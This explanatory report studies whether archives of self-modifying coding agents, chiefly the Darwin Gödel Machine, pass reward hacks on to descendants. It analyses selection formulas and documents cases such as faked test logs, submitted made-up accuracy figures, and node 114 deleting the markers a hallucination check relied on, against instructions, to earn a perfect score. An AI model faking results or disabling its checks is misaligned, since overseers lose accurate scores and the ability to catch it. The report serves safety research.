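# Whether open-ended archives of self-modifying agents preserve reward-hacking lineages

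## What is an open-ended archive of self-modifying agents, and which hacks can be inherited?

An open-ended archive of self-modifying agents stores past versions of an AI program that edits its own code. Each version comes from an edit to an earlier one, and almost any stored version can be the starting point for the next edit. Researchers keep the old versions because a search that builds only on the best version so far tends to stop improving.

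These systems score each new variant, and a variant can raise its score by cheating, for example by switching off a check or writing a false result into a record. If the archive keeps that variant and later breeds from it, the descendants may inherit the cheat along with the useful code. Whether they do depends first on what a child copies from its parent.

### Agents, harnesses and scorers

A present-day AI agent consists of a language model, which is a neural network that reads and writes text, and the ordinary program code around it. This code includes the model's prompts, the tools it can call, its memory, and the control flow that determines what happens after each reply. It is usually called the agent harness, though *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "scaffold". Retraining the model is slow but has lasting effects, while editing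 the harness is quicker and easier to undo. The self-modifying agents discussed here edit their own harness but not the model, so the first and last variants can use the same neural network.

*Self-Evolving Coding Agents* (Zhou, Hu and colleagues, 2026) counts a change towards self-evolution only if the agent keeps it as part of itself and reuses it in later work. Fixing a bug in somebody else's web framework leaves the agent unchanged, but adding a better file editor to its own tools affects every bug it tackles afterwards. A cheat can likewise be confined to one task or become part of the agent and be reused in later ones.

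The scorer is the set of tests, scripts and logs outside the agent that turn a variant's behaviour into a number. Many papers confusingly call this a harness too. Ideally the agent never touches the scorer, but the scorer often has to read files and logs that the agent harness wrote, which gives the agent a way to cheat.

### The loop of the Darwin Gödel Machine

*Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) introduced the system that most of this question is about. The name alludes to the Gödel machine, Jürgen Schmidhuber's hypothetical program that rewrites itself only once it has proved that the rewrite will help. Nobody can supply such proofs without restrictive assumptions, so the Darwin Gödel Machine (DGM) tests each rewrite on a benchmark instead. This method depends on the benchmark score reflecting real improvement.

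A run begins with one plain coding agent, which has a tool for shell commands and a tool for viewing and overwriting files. Each iteration then goes through the same steps:

1. The program draws a parent from the archive at random. The odds rise with a variant's score and fall with the number of working children it already has, and every variant short of a perfect score keeps some chance.
2. A separate language model reads the parent's code and the log of a task that the parent failed. It proposes one general improvement and writes it up as a feature request.
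3. The parent carries out the request as if it were an ordinary programming job, except that the code it edits is a copy of its own. The edited copy is the child.
4. The child attempts 10 benchmark tasks and, if it shows that it can edit code at all, 50 more. On the main benchmark, the strongest variants go on to another 140.
5. If the child runs and can still edit a codebase, it enters the archive with its score. Otherwise the program discards it.

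A child can enter the archive even if it scores lower than its parent, and no step in the loop checks how it got its score. It does need basic editing ability, which only 51.3% of the children had on SWE-bench, a benchmark of real bug reports from open-source Python projects.

After 80 iterations the best variant solved 50.0% of the SWE-bench tasks, against 20.0% for the starting agent. A good part of this gain must be real. When Zhang and colleagues ran both agents with a newer model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the starting agent solved 19.0% and the evolved one 59.5%. The evolved agent also scored 28.9% on Polyglot, against 14.2% for the starting agent, although this set of programming exercises in several languages had played no part in its evolution. These results don't rule out hacks, because one variant can contain both a genuine improvement and a cheat, and a benchmark total doesn't separate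 them.

The DGM's agents could not edit the rules for storing variants and choosing parents, which stayed fixed throughout. A successor system in *Hyperagents* (2026) also lets agents modify the procedure by which they propose their own improvements, so a child can inherit changes to more of the system.

### Why old variants stay

The argument for keeping mediocre variants predates language-model agents. In *Abandoning Objectives*, Lehman and Stanley (2011) argued that a score can steer a search away from its goal. Their example is the woven finger trap. Pulling your fingers apart looks like progress but tightens the trap, so you have to push them together to get free, which looks like a step backwards. A search that rewards only visible progress will never select that move. Such a move is called a stepping stone, and it is worth keeping for what it leads to, regardless of its current score.

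Their remedy, novelty search, drops the goal and rewards behaviour that differs from earlier behaviour. The novelty of a candidate x is its average distance from its k nearest neighbours,

ρ(x) = (1/k) Σᵢ dist(x, μᵢ),

where the neighbours μᵢ come from the current population and from an archive of past behaviours. Lehman and Stanley tried this on simulated robots in a maze full of dead ends that lie close to the exit. Selection for closeness to the exit solved the hard maze in 3 of 40 runs. Selection for ending up somewhere new solved it in 39 of 40. The advantage had limits, though. When they removed two outer walls, so that a robot could be "novel" by wandering off into empty space, novelty search succeeded in only 5 of 100 runs and the score-based search in 2.

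The DGM borrows the archive from novelty search, which ignores scores and uses the archive mainly to record where the search has been. The DGM selects parents from its archive, and variants with higher scores are more likely to be selected. A hack that raises a variant's score therefore also raises its chance of becoming a parent. In pure novelty search, the hack would have this effect only if it produced new behaviour.

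Zhang and colleagues found that the full archive reached 50.0% on SWE-bench, compared with 39.7% when always editing the best variant so far and 23.0% when always editing the latest one. On a subset of Polyglot, the figures were 38.0%, 30.0% and 14.0%. The size of the SWE-bench gap should be treated with some caution, because a single run costs about $22,000 and they report repeat runs only for Polyglot. Still, the ancestry of the best SWE-bench variant shows how keeping lower-scoring variants can lead to better ones. At iterations 4 and 56, a child scored below its parent, but the line later outscored every earlier variant. *What Improves, Who Drives It* (2026) concludes more generally that, in systems that retain old agents or search experience, a useful lineage (the chain of ancestors behind a variant) need not improve at every generation.

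A system that keeps only its latest version carries a hack forward until a later edit happens to remove it, because it has no other branch to return to. A system that always edits its best version keeps editing a hacked variant for as long as the hack gives it the top score. An archive also stores the hacked variant and can produce new agents from it long afterwards, but it keeps the clean ancestor too, so the search can start again from there.

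### What counts as reward hacking

Reward hacking means raising the measured score without doing better at what the score is meant to measure. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) restates a related formal definition from Skalse and others, in which a true reward and its proxy are "hackable" if one way of behaving scores strictly higher than another on the proxy but strictly lower on the true reward. This is a property of the scorer, not of any agent, and most practical test suites presumably have it. The definition does not address whether a given agent will ever find such a behavior, or how much damage follows if it does.

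Three plain cases cover most of what follows.

- Test tampering: an agent whose job is to make a failing test pass edits the test. Thaman (2026), in *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, files under tampering any change to a verifier, a scoring script or other evaluation code that alters what gets measured.
- A faked tool log: the agent writes text that looks like the output of a test run, with every test passing, and never runs the tests.
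- Hard-coded answers: the agent's program recognises a known test case, by its filename for instance, and returns a stored answer.

The DGM could have produced agents with hard-coded answers, because the model that diagnoses a parent's failures has access to the benchmark's private tests, though the agent solving the task does not. Zhang and colleagues read logs and edits by hand and found no sign of memorised answers. Hidden evaluation, in which neither the variant nor whatever guides its edits has access to the test data, would have removed this possibility without relying on manual inspection.

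How long a cheat lasts depends on what it changes. Some cheats affect only a single task. In one of Thaman's runs, the model DeepSeek-R1-Zero had to build a five-step machine-learning pipeline. It read the submission checker, inferred that the checker never opened the trained model file, and submitted made-up but plausible accuracy figures with an empty file. The agent's own code did not change.

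An edit to the code that runs or scores variants lasts longer. In *Auditing Harness Tampering in Self-Improving Agents*, Wang, Zhang and Shao (2026) give the example of a large, mostly harmless change in which two lines overwrite the computed accuracy with 1.0 just before the program saves it. They define harness tampering as any self-edit that breaks the integrity of how variants are run, scored, selected, recorded or passed on. This definition is broader than reward hacking because it ignores both the model's intent and whether the variant gained anything. For example, an edit that muddles which variant produced which result is tampering even if no score changes.

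A false record can also mislead the agent itself. In *The Darwin Gödel Machine*, a public account of the system it built with a university laboratory, Sakana AI describes a faked test log that became part of the agent's context, the text its model reads before the next step. The agent then continued as though its changes had passed the tests. This can happen without any scorer accepting the fake log, and the score may well suffer because the code hasn't been tested. It is strictly a reward hack only if a scorer counts the fake log as a success.

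### Inherited and recurring hacks

To tell whether an archive preserves reward hacks, we have to separate inherited hacks from recurring ones. An inherited hack is in a variant's code and is copied to its children. A recurring hack comes from the underlying model, which produces it independently in any variant, including the first, so it would appear even without an archive.

Recurring hacks are well documented. Thaman tested 13 models, with nothing passed from one run to the next, and found exploit rates from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. In *BAITBENCH* (2026), a benchmark that plants optional shortcuts in machine-learning tasks, 57.1% of runs by seven frontier agents counted as reward hacking. Either result is enough to show that a variant in an archive can cheat without having learned to from its ancestors. The rates themselves are not comparable, because the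 benchmarks differ in how easy they make cheating.

Every inherited hack began as something a model wrote. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) reports an example from a user of AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system that evolves programs for a task without editing itself. The user said AlphaEvolve had created a new type of list and changed what "length" meant for it. Once the model had written that hack, any program bred from the hacked one could inherit it without the model inventing it again.

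Of the DGM's two best-known incidents, one seems to be a recurring hack and the other an inherited one. Zhang and colleagues attribute the faked logs to the frozen model, which tends to write out imaginary tool calls when its input grows very long. The other incident was a self-edit that removed the markers a hallucination check relied on, and a child would have copied that edit with the rest of the code. Deleting the variant and its descendants removes an inherited hack but not a recurring one, while replacing the model may cure a recurring hack but leave an inherited one in place. A decent way to tell the two apart would be to run the original harness with the same model to see whether the hack still appears, then run the suspect harness with a different model to see whether it persists.

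In an intermediate case, a harness edit changes how often the model cheats without itself containing a cheat. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (2026) reports hacking rates of 55%, 39% and 32% at three successive points along one lineage, measured on tasks outside the selection benchmark. The rate fell in this lineage, but a harness edit could also raise it.

A child can inherit more than program code. *Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems* (2026) calls agent evolution Lamarckian, after the theory that offspring inherit what their parents acquired in life. For example, a poisoned memory can pass directly to the next generation without being selected for. A false note in a copied memory file therefore counts as an inherited hack. The DGM has a similar but weaker channel. Its diagnosing model reads the parent's logs, so a false log could influence the child's next edit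 without being copied into the child's code.

### Five meanings of "preserve"

To say that an archive preserves hacks can mean at least five things, and evidence for one is often no evidence for the others.

In the weakest sense, an archive preserves a hack by storing it. The DGM's entry rule makes this almost automatic, unless the hack also breaks the variant's ability to run or to edit code. Storage alone does little harm if the program never chooses the hacked variant as a parent, and in a run of only 80 iterations, a low-scoring variant may never be chosen.

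A stronger claim is that a growing fraction of the archive carries the hack. This can be tested by measuring the clade, which is a variant together with all its descendants. Clade size alone proves little, because a successful clade can also inherit edits that did not contribute to its success. A fair test compares the hack's clade with those of harmless edits of the same age.

The hack may also reach the lineage of the best agent. This matters most in practice, since people take the best agent out of the archive and use it. If the run recorded each variant's parent, this is fairly easy to check. Wang and colleagues followed those links in recorded DGM runs and report flagged edits that lasted from the early iterations to the final agent.

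Last, hacks with separate origins may combine in one variant. A DGM child has a single parent, so its hacks can only accumulate along one line of descent. Other designs also allow hacks to combine across lineages. *What Improves, Who Drives It* mentions a system called MGM that uses evidence from several lineages to guide an edit.

A recurring hack can produce nearly all of this without being inherited. If the frozen model cheats at a steady rate in every variant, hacked behaviour will appear in stored variants, chosen parents and the best agent's ancestors, even if no child has copied any code for the hack. Showing inheritance therefore requires finding the code that the child received, as well as counting cheats across the archive.

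## What did the Darwin Gödel Machine's agents fake or disable?

In 2025, a DGM variant deleted the markers that a hallucination check relied on. Zhang and colleagues published the edit in an appendix, which shows the code that a child of that variant would inherit. They had set up the experiment to stop the model from reporting test runs that never happened. Sakana AI presents both the deletion and the false reports as reward hacking.

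### The test run that never happened

The invented tests came from Claude 3.5 Sonnet (New), the Anthropic model that the agents used in the SWE-bench runs. Normally the model outputs a tool request, the harness runs the tool, and the harness adds the real output to the model's input, which grows because it includes every earlier request and result. Zhang and colleagues found that when this input became very long, Claude tended to write both the command and its output as ordinary text instead of requesting the tool, so no tool ran.

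Their printed example concerns a bug in Django, a Python web framework. Claude said it would run the tests, then typed a test command, a list of six tests each marked "ok", and a total time of 0.001 seconds. It explained what each test had verified, said the run was so short because the tests only simulate the database program, and concluded that it had fixed the bug.

The invented passage has the same layout as the harness's records, with the tool's name, then its input, then its result. This suggests a mundane cause, since a long context is full of such records and a model trained to continue text may produce another. Zhang and colleagues don't test this explanation, but they call the behaviour hallucination and reserve the term "objective hacking" for the deleted markers.

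Hallucination seems the better name for the false log. SWE-bench scores an agent by running private tests on its changes to the repository, so a made-up pass doesn't raise its score. The log also doesn't have to mislead OpenAI's o1, the model that plans the next self-edit, because the DGM gives it the official test results along with the agent's log.

Claude can invent tool output in any variant, including the first, so the problem is recurring rather than inherited. The harness still affects how often it happens. One improvement the DGM found was to show the model its earlier attempts, which lengthens the context and might make invented output more common. Other edits give Claude fewer chances to invent output. In the lineage of the best Polyglot variant, the harness runs the tests itself and reads the exit code, a number that signals whether a program succeeded or failed, so Claude can't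 make up the result at that step.

### Three tasks and a score out of two

Zhang and colleagues then tried to evolve a cure. They kept the DGM's loop and changed only the tasks and the scoring. Each variant attempted 3 SWE-bench tasks, on the reasoning that a model which invents tool calls on one task will probably do so on others. The score no longer measured how many bugs the variant fixed. Each task earned between 0 and 2 points instead:

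- up to 1 point if the logs contained no invented tool use;
- up to 1 further point, available only if the logs were clean, if Claude used tools in all of its calls.

The variant's score was its average over the three tasks. Without the second point, an agent could have earned full marks by no longer using tools.

To detect invented tool use, the agent's code added special markers to the record whenever a tool ran. A separate function then searched Claude's plain text for the same markers. Only the agent's code was supposed to write them, so a marker in Claude's text meant that Claude had imitated a record.

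This check is weak because it treats a missing marker as a sign that nothing was faked. Claude presumably copied whatever record format it saw in its context. If the real records lost their markers, its imitations would probably lose them too, and the check would find nothing. Every variant could edit the code that wrote the markers, since it was part of the agent harness. The agents had instructions to leave the markers alone, but the setup did not enforce those instructions.

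The run lasted 150 iterations, compared with 80 in the main experiments. Zhang and colleagues number the variants as nodes in a family tree and single out two from this run, nodes 96 and 114.

Node 96 scored 1.67, the second-highest score of the run. If each point was all-or-nothing, it earned five of six points across its three tasks. The missing point must then be one for using tools, because a task with an invented call earns nothing. That would mean the check found no invented calls in any of the tasks. But three tasks are a very small sample, and Zhang and colleagues say only that node 96 addresses the problem "to some extent".

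Node 96's ancestors first improved the logging of tool use so that the agent could better detect invented calls. They then tried several remedies, including deleting an invented call from Claude's text when the harness determined that no tool had run. Zhang and colleagues regard node 96 as free of hacking, but this remedy is closer to hacking than their description suggests. Deleting the passage also deletes the markers that the check searches for, so the score could rise while Claude went on inventing calls. The deletion does help if it happens before Claude's next turn, because the agent then can't build on a false test result.

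### The edit that produced node 114

Node 114 reached a perfect score of 2.0 after only two modifications in its lineage. The second changed the function in the agent's main file that runs the conversation with Claude.

The parent logged every real tool call as three entries, with separate markers for the tool's name, input and result. It then logged Claude's reply to the result under a fourth marker. Node 114's code replaces the first three entries with a single "tool invocation" record, which has ordinary fields for the name, input and result. If Claude replies, the code puts the reply in a similar record. A comment in the new code describes this as using a structured format instead of text markers.

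The check depended on the old markers, and without them it no longer detected invented tool use. The new log still contains every tool name, input and result, so a programmer who didn't know about the check might well approve the edit as tidying up. Zhang and colleagues report that node 114 had not solved the underlying problem. They don't explain how it also earned the second point on every task, which should have required some evidence of tool use.

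It is harder to tell whether either model meant to defeat the check. The Decoder's news report *Sakana AI's Darwin-Gödel Machine evolves by rewriting its own code* describes the removal of the markers as deliberate, but Zhang and colleagues don't make that claim. Claude wrote the edit without access to the checking functions, and o1 normally writes the feature requests. Their appendix includes the code for node 114 but not the request behind it, so either model could have come up with the plan to drop the markers. Whatever the motive, the edit broke an explicit instruction and gave the variant a score it didn't deserve.

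Every child of node 114 would inherit this hack by starting from the edited file, and could pass the check without any new cheating. The hack would also make real progress harder to see, because once the markers are gone, a descendant that fabricates every test run can get the same score as one that fabricates none. Selection among these descendants therefore can't favour those that don't fabricate.

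### Did node 114 have descendants?

Zhang and colleagues drew this run's family tree, but they don't state in the caption or text whether node 114 had children. The guide to their released code doesn't list the hallucination experiment, but it links to model logs from all the experiments shown in the paper, and those logs may well contain the answer.

The published rules suggest that node 114 had no descendants. The DGM draws parents only from variants with less than a perfect score, and Zhang and colleagues describe no change to this rule for the hallucination run. If they applied it as written, node 114 could not have become a parent, because it scored 2.0 out of 2. Its hack would then have been stored but not passed on, and only because the score was perfect. A hack that raised a variant's score to just below the maximum would have made that variant more likely to be chosen as a parent.

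Node 114 was only two edits away from the starting agent, but it appeared about three quarters of the way through the run if the node numbers follow the order of creation. Its parent would have been a very early kind of variant, which an archive keeps as a possible stepping stone, and going back to it in this case led to a hack.

### Hiding the check

Zhang and colleagues hid the checking functions from the agents while the agents edited their code. They report that objective hacking happened more often when the functions were visible. This is plausible, since an agent that can read the check can work out which edit would defeat it. But they report this in a single sentence, without counts for either condition or the number of runs, so the size of the effect is unknown.

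The comparison implies that node 114's hack wasn't the only one. Sakana AI likewise writes that the DGM removed the markers "in some cases", but neither account gives a total.

Node 114 cheated even though the functions were hidden. The agent could still see the markers in its own code, and the instruction to leave them alone hinted that they mattered. Zhang and colleagues say the functions were hidden from the coding agent, but not whether o1 could see them when it wrote its feature requests. If it could, a request might have passed information about the check to the agent.

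The more basic problem was that the check relied on records written by the variant's own code. Better secrecy would not have fixed this, because an agent could break those records by accident during a clean-up and get the same perfect score. Having the host program write the log, outside the variant's reach, would have prevented this particular hack.

It isn't entirely clear how much of the scorer the DGM's agents could edit. In their main discussion of safety, Zhang and colleagues say self-modification was limited to the agent's own Python code, but their ethics statement extends the scope to that code "and evaluation harnesses". This may just be loose wording, but taken literally, it would mean the agents could edit at least part of the scorer.

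### How easy was the hack to catch?

Zhang and colleagues report "no evidence of harmful or malicious behavior" in the agents and say the self-modifications focused primarily on coding ability. Shortly before describing the hacks, Sakana AI goes further and says the changes focused "solely" on coding ability. The claim about harm is fair if harm means damage outside the experiment. The agents ran in isolated sandboxes with time limits and restricted network access, and nothing suggests that node 114 escaped. But the markers were in node 114's own code, so it could cheat on its score without touching the computer that the sandbox protects.

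Sakana AI also credits the DGM's "transparent, traceable lineage" with making the hack easy to catch. The DGM records each change and the parent it came from, so a researcher can trace a suspicious score to the edit that produced it. Zhang and colleagues add that this record lets researchers roll changes back and analyse them later. If the system had overwritten its code and kept no history, the researchers would have found it much harder to explain the perfect score.

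But a record of every change helps only if somebody examines the right one. The researchers had plenty of reasons to examine node 114. It had a perfect score after two modifications, on a test they had designed, and they knew which markers should have been in the log. The edit that removed those markers was short and confined to one file.

A hack in the main runs would have been harder to notice. Node 6 of the SWE-bench run, for example, came from a several-page edit to the file-editing tool, including new tests, and scored an unremarkable 23.3%. Zhang and colleagues inspected logs and edits by hand but don't say how many they read or how they chose them. In a later outside audit, Wang and colleagues used a language model and a broader definition of tampering, and flagged 63.1% of the iterations in the DGM's main runs. That figure can't be read as a rate of hacks like node 114's, but it does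 make the manual review's lack of findings less reassuring.

Sakana AI concedes that catching a hack afterwards is not enough and that preventing such attempts needs more work. Zhang and colleagues are confident that their own experiments were never unsafe, but they think scaled-up versions could be.

The hallucination experiment is good evidence that the DGM can produce an inheritable hack. It can't show how often this happens, because the published account covers one run and describes one hack in detail. The models also date from 2024. Newer models may invent fewer tool calls, which would reduce the original problem, but there is little reason to expect them to disable fewer checks, since BAITBENCH found high rates of reward hacking among frontier agents in 2026. A more capable model might also disable a check without leaving a clue as obvious as a missing marker.

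## How does the rule for choosing parents decide whether a hack spreads?

Each DGM child has a single parent, so a hack in the archive spreads only when the program picks a parent that carries it and the edit leaves the hack in place. *DarwinX* (2026), which introduces another system for evolving agent harnesses, argues that such systems share much the same loop of editing and testing and differ mainly in how they select.

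### The DGM's formula

The DGM gives each variant a weight and draws parents at random in proportion to these weights. Zhang and colleagues define the weight as

w = s × h, where

s = 1 / (1 + exp(−10(α − 0.5))) and h = 1 / (1 + n).

Here α is the variant's score, from 0 to 1, and n is the number of its children that can still edit code. A variant's chance of selection is its weight divided by the total weight of all eligible variants.

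The score factor s follows an S-shaped curve. It is about 0.05 for a score of 0.2, 0.5 for a score of 0.5, and 0.98 for a score of 0.9. A hack that lifts a variant's score from 0.2 to 0.5 multiplies its weight by more than ten, while one that lifts it from 0.5 to 0.9 nearly doubles the weight. Since the DGM's first agent solved only 20.0% of the SWE-bench tasks, a hack helps a variant most early in a run, when the other variants are still weak. If one hacked variant scored 0.9, ten others scored 0.2, and none had children, the hacked variant would have 67% of the total weight.

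The term h, which Zhang and colleagues call a novelty bonus, depends only on how many children a variant has. Two variants with the same number of children get the same bonus, whether they are nearly identical or very different. Children that can't edit code don't count, so a parent that keeps producing them loses no selection weight.

The DGM never deletes a variant from the archive, but it never selects one with a perfect score as a parent. A variant that solves 59 of 60 tasks still has a score factor of 0.99, close to the maximum. A hack therefore spreads best if it raises a variant's score to just below perfect.

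This exclusion probably exists because a variant with a perfect score has no failed tasks to work on. According to *Does Failure Feedback Direct Agent Self-Modification?* (2026), which analyses the DGM's released logs, the program chooses what a parent should work on by drawing one of the tasks that the parent failed. It always does this on Polyglot, but on SWE-bench it sometimes sets a general goal instead, such as coping with very long inputs.

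A partial hack would distort this step too. If it turns some failures into false passes, those tasks can no longer be drawn, and the model that plans the next edit is shown only failures that the hack missed. The hacked lineage would then get less help with its real weaknesses.

It is less clear how the exclusion worked in the hallucination experiment, where scores ran from 0 to 2. Zhang and colleagues say they kept all other settings from the main experiments. Taken literally, this excludes every variant with a score of 1 or more, including nodes 96 (1.67) and 114 (2.0). If they halved the scores first, node 114 was still excluded, but node 96 had a score factor of 0.97 and was an excellent candidate. The guide to their code names the program that runs the loop, DGM_outer.py, but doesn't explain how it treats scores above 1. Node 114 would have no children on either reading, but on the literal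 one the search would also not have built on node 96, which Zhang and colleagues regard as its best honest result.

### A worked example

Suppose an archive holds ten honest variants that score 0.5 and one hacked variant that scores 0.9 but would have scored 0.5 without the hack. None of them has children. Each honest variant has a weight of 0.5 and the hacked one has a weight of 0.982, so the hacked variant has a 16.4% chance of being chosen as the next parent, compared with 9.1% without the hack.

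Now suppose the hacked variant has produced four working children, all of which inherit the hack and score 0.9. The parent's weight falls to 0.982 / 5 = 0.196, and its chance of selection drops to 2.2%. But the children have no children yet, so each has the full weight of 0.982. Together the parent and its children have a weight of 4.124 out of 9.124, or 45.2%.

A clade of the same shape without the hack would have 29.6%. Much of the hacked clade's advantage therefore comes from having had four children, which might happen to any variant through a few lucky draws.

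The novelty bonus restrains a single variant but not its clade. When a variant with n working children gains another one with the same score, the weight of its clade rises by

s × (1 − 1 / ((n + 1)(n + 2))).

This is half of s for the first child and nearly all of s once there are several children. Dropping the bonus from the formula would raise the hacked clade's share in the example only from 45.2% to 49.5%.

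If children keep inheriting the hack, the hacked share keeps rising on average, because each hacked child adds almost twice as much weight as an honest one. The advantage shrinks as honest variants improve. A hacked score of 0.9 gives a variant only about 3% more weight than an honest score of 0.8, because the curve is nearly flat between those scores.

A hack would spread more slowly in practice than in the example. Only about half of the DGM's children on SWE-bench could edit code, so four working children would take about eight selections, a tenth of a full run. Some edits would also lower the score or delete the hack.

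### Hacks that leave the score alone

The formula doesn't favor a hack that leaves the score unchanged. In the example, the hack's expected share of the weight stays at 9.1%, because nothing distinguishes its clade from the other ten. The actual share could end up much higher or lower, depending on which variants happen to have children early.

Such a hack can also spread if it is in the same agent's code as a useful change. Zhang and colleagues identify node 24 of the SWE-bench run as a key innovation that led to an "explosion" of later variants. Its edit gave the agent a command that replaces one exact piece of text in a file. If node 24's code had also contained a harmless-looking flaw, a large part of the archive could have inherited it.

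How long the flaw lasts then depends on the edits. The best evidence comes from a study of plagiarism, *What Survives Self-Evolution*, in which Li, Li and colleagues (2026) put a secret mark into an agent harness and ran the harness through programs that automatically improve such code. The mark was the order of nearly tied entries in a table that an agent used to find household objects in a text-based game. The order had no measurable effect on success, and the rewriting model didn't know about it, so the mark is a decent stand-in for a hack that doesn't affect the score.

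With selection switched off, Llama-3.3-70B preserved 99.9% of the secret order per rewrite, while gpt-oss-120b preserved 0.2%. When rewriting the file, gpt-oss-120b usually copied a few rows and added a comment that the rest were unchanged. The improvement program then saved this shortened file as the new version. An inherited hack could disappear in the same way.

The editing format also affected how often the table survived. The model Qwen3.6 changed or lost the table in 0.7% of edits when it made small patches, compared with 45.8% when it rewrote the whole file. If each edit carried this risk independently, the table would have a 93% chance of surviving ten patches unchanged and a 0.2% chance of surviving ten full rewrites.

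The editing tool of the DGM's first agent could change a file only by overwriting all of it. Node 24's new command made smaller changes possible. It probably also made its descendants less likely to lose an inherited hack by accident, because code that an edit doesn't touch stays as it was. This is an inference from a different system.

Li and colleagues also found that Qwen3.6 tended to delete code that looked arbitrary. It changed or lost one version of the table, which used numbers instead of names, in 52.5% of rewrites. A truthful comment about where the table came from reduced this to 23.3%, and an instruction to keep the table reduced it to 11.4%. An unrelated comment of the same length made no detectable difference. A hack with a plausible explanation beside it, like the one in node 114, may therefore last longer than an unexplained one. However, the truthful comment had no detectable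 effect on another model, gpt-6-luna.

Selection can protect neutral code indirectly if removing it tends to break something else. When the improvement program compared versions on only 3 games, accepted edits lost the tables 29 times, close to the 30.2 expected from the model's habits. With 10 games per comparison, losses fell to 14% of the expected number. But most of the edits that deleted the tables at 10 games also broke the file, so selection was mainly rejecting broken files. A hack would get the same protection if removing it tended to break working code. The DGM's main runs, which could test a variant on 60 or more tasks, should detect such damage better than its hallucination run, which used 3. The DGM would still keep a damaged child that could edit code, but would choose it as a parent less often.

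### What other rules do with the same hack

According to the documentation page *generate loop*, the code for the successor system in *Hyperagents* can select a parent at random, take the latest or best variant, or make a draw weighted by score alone or by both score and number of children. Other systems select by niche or by novelty. *Huxley-Gödel Machine* (Wang, Piękos and colleagues, 2026) selects variants by how well their descendants perform.

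The table gives the hacked variant's chance of becoming the next parent under each of these rules, using the archive from the worked example before any agent has children.

| Selection rule | Hack raises the score to 0.9 | Hack leaves the score at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| DGM | 16.4% | 9.1% |
| Random choice | 9.1% | 9.1% |
| Always the best | 100% | 9.1%, with ties broken at random |
| Always the latest | 100% if it is the newest, otherwise 0% | The same |
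| Best in each niche, with eleven niches | 9.1% | 9.1% |
| Pure novelty search | Depends on its behaviour | Depends on its behaviour |
| Huxley-Gödel Machine, with 60 tests per variant | Over 99% | 9.1% |

A hack that inflates scores spreads most easily when the rule is to always edit the highest-scoring variant. The hack doesn't need to raise the score by much, because one falsely passed task is enough to decide between two variants that would otherwise tie. A hack that doesn't raise the score spreads only if the top variant happens to carry it.

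A rule that always edits the latest working variant ignores scores, so a variant gains no advantage by inflating its score. Both kinds of hack last until an edit removes them, which takes equally long unless one is easier to delete.

MAP-Elites, which Jean-Baptiste Mouret and Jeff Clune introduced in 2015, is one of the quality-diversity algorithms that Zhang and colleagues count among the DGM's forerunners. It sorts candidates into niches by chosen features and keeps only the best in each. For coding agents, the niches might be combinations of code length and number of tools. In the basic version, the program picks parents evenly from the occupied niches, so a hacked variant can't dominate by score alone. But if it outscores the honest variant in its niche, the program discards the honest one, and the same can happen in any other niche its descendants reach. A hack that doesn't affect the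 score has no such advantage, unless it changes one of the features and so opens a new niche.

Under pure novelty search, a hack helps a variant only by making its behaviour look new, and this advantage fades as similar variants fill the archive. If a hacked variant's children all behave alike, they reduce each other's novelty. This limits the spread of the variant's whole lineage, which the DGM's so-called novelty bonus does not do.

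Some newer systems keep the DGM's general formula and change the details. *Self-Modifying Lean Proof Agents with Verifier-Grounded Benchmark Coevolution* (2026) multiplies a variant's solve rate by the difficulty of its tasks, then divides by one plus the variant's number of children. The count includes untested children, so that parallel draws don't all favour the same parent. With tasks of equal difficulty, this rule would select the hacked variant in the example 15.3% of the time, almost the same rate as under the DGM's rule.

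The hyperagent code penalizes parents for having children less than the DGM does, until the eleventh child. According to its documentation page *evolution loop*, the child factor is exp(−(n/8)³) for a parent with n children. A parent with four children therefore keeps 88% of its weight, compared with 20% in the DGM. Using this penalty in the worked example raises the hacked clade's share only to 49.0%, because most of the weight belongs to the children.

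Two other changes in *Hyperagents* could help a hack more. Variants with perfect scores remain eligible as parents, so a hack that produces a perfect score can now be passed on. The midpoint of the score curve also moves with the average score of the current leaders. Suppose the leaders are all hacked variants scoring 0.9, which puts the midpoint at 0.9, and the curve is as steep as the DGM's. A hacked variant would then have about 28 times the weight of an honest one scoring 0.5, compared with about twice the weight under the DGM's fixed midpoint. The moving midpoint is sensible when scores are honest, because it keeps separating strong variants as the whole archive improves, but false scores among the leaders would cause it to weight honest variants as if they were weak.

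In one set of experiments, the hyperagents also began to modify parent selection. Agents that can edit the selection rule could tamper with it.

### Choosing parents by their descendants

The biologist Julian Huxley's notion of clades inspired the Huxley-Gödel Machine (HGM). Wang, Piękos and colleagues argue that a variant's score doesn't necessarily show how good a parent it will be, because a mediocre variant may be easy to improve, while a strong one may be impossible to improve further.

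The HGM therefore pools the test results of each variant's clade. Its estimate of a variant's promise is

passes in the clade / (passes in the clade + failures in the clade).

The program chooses between variants by Thompson sampling, a standard method for balancing exploration against known success. For each variant, it draws a random pass rate from the range that fits the clade's record, then edits the variant with the highest draw. Little-tested clades have wide ranges, so their variants sometimes get the highest draw. The draws follow the record more closely as the budget runs out.

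The HGM also separates editing from testing. The DGM tests each new child on a block of tasks straight away, but the HGM can test any variant on one more task at any time, and it favours variants that have done well so far. A variant that gets an early lead by cheating therefore gets more tests, which add more false passes to its clade's record.

Suppose a variant passes 54 of 60 tests by cheating, and each of its four children also takes 60 tests. If the children inherit the hack and do equally well, the clade has passed 270 of 300 tests, so the pooled estimate stays at 90% but is based on five times as much evidence. If the cheat was a one-off and each child passes only 30 tests, the clade has passed 174 of 300, and the estimate falls to 58%. The DGM would keep the parent's score at 0.9 in both cases.

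The HGM is thus better than the DGM at discounting a lucky or unrepeatable cheat, but it strongly rewards a hack that is inherited. It also credits the hacked variant's unhacked ancestors, because their clades include the false passes. This could occasionally help by returning the search to a parent without the hack. A hack that doesn't affect test results isn't rewarded this way and spreads only with the useful code around it.

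Wang, Piękos and colleagues tested how well the number each rule uses to choose parents predicted the best score among a variant's descendants. On 60 SWE-bench tasks, the correlation was 0.778 for the HGM's pooled estimate, 0.285 for the DGM and 0.444 for SICA, which always edits its best variant. To keep the comparison fair, they left the branch containing the best descendant out of the HGM's estimate. These correlations give more weight to estimates based on more tests. Without the weighting, the HGM's lead was much smaller, at 0.512 against 0.406 for the DGM and 0.444 for SICA.

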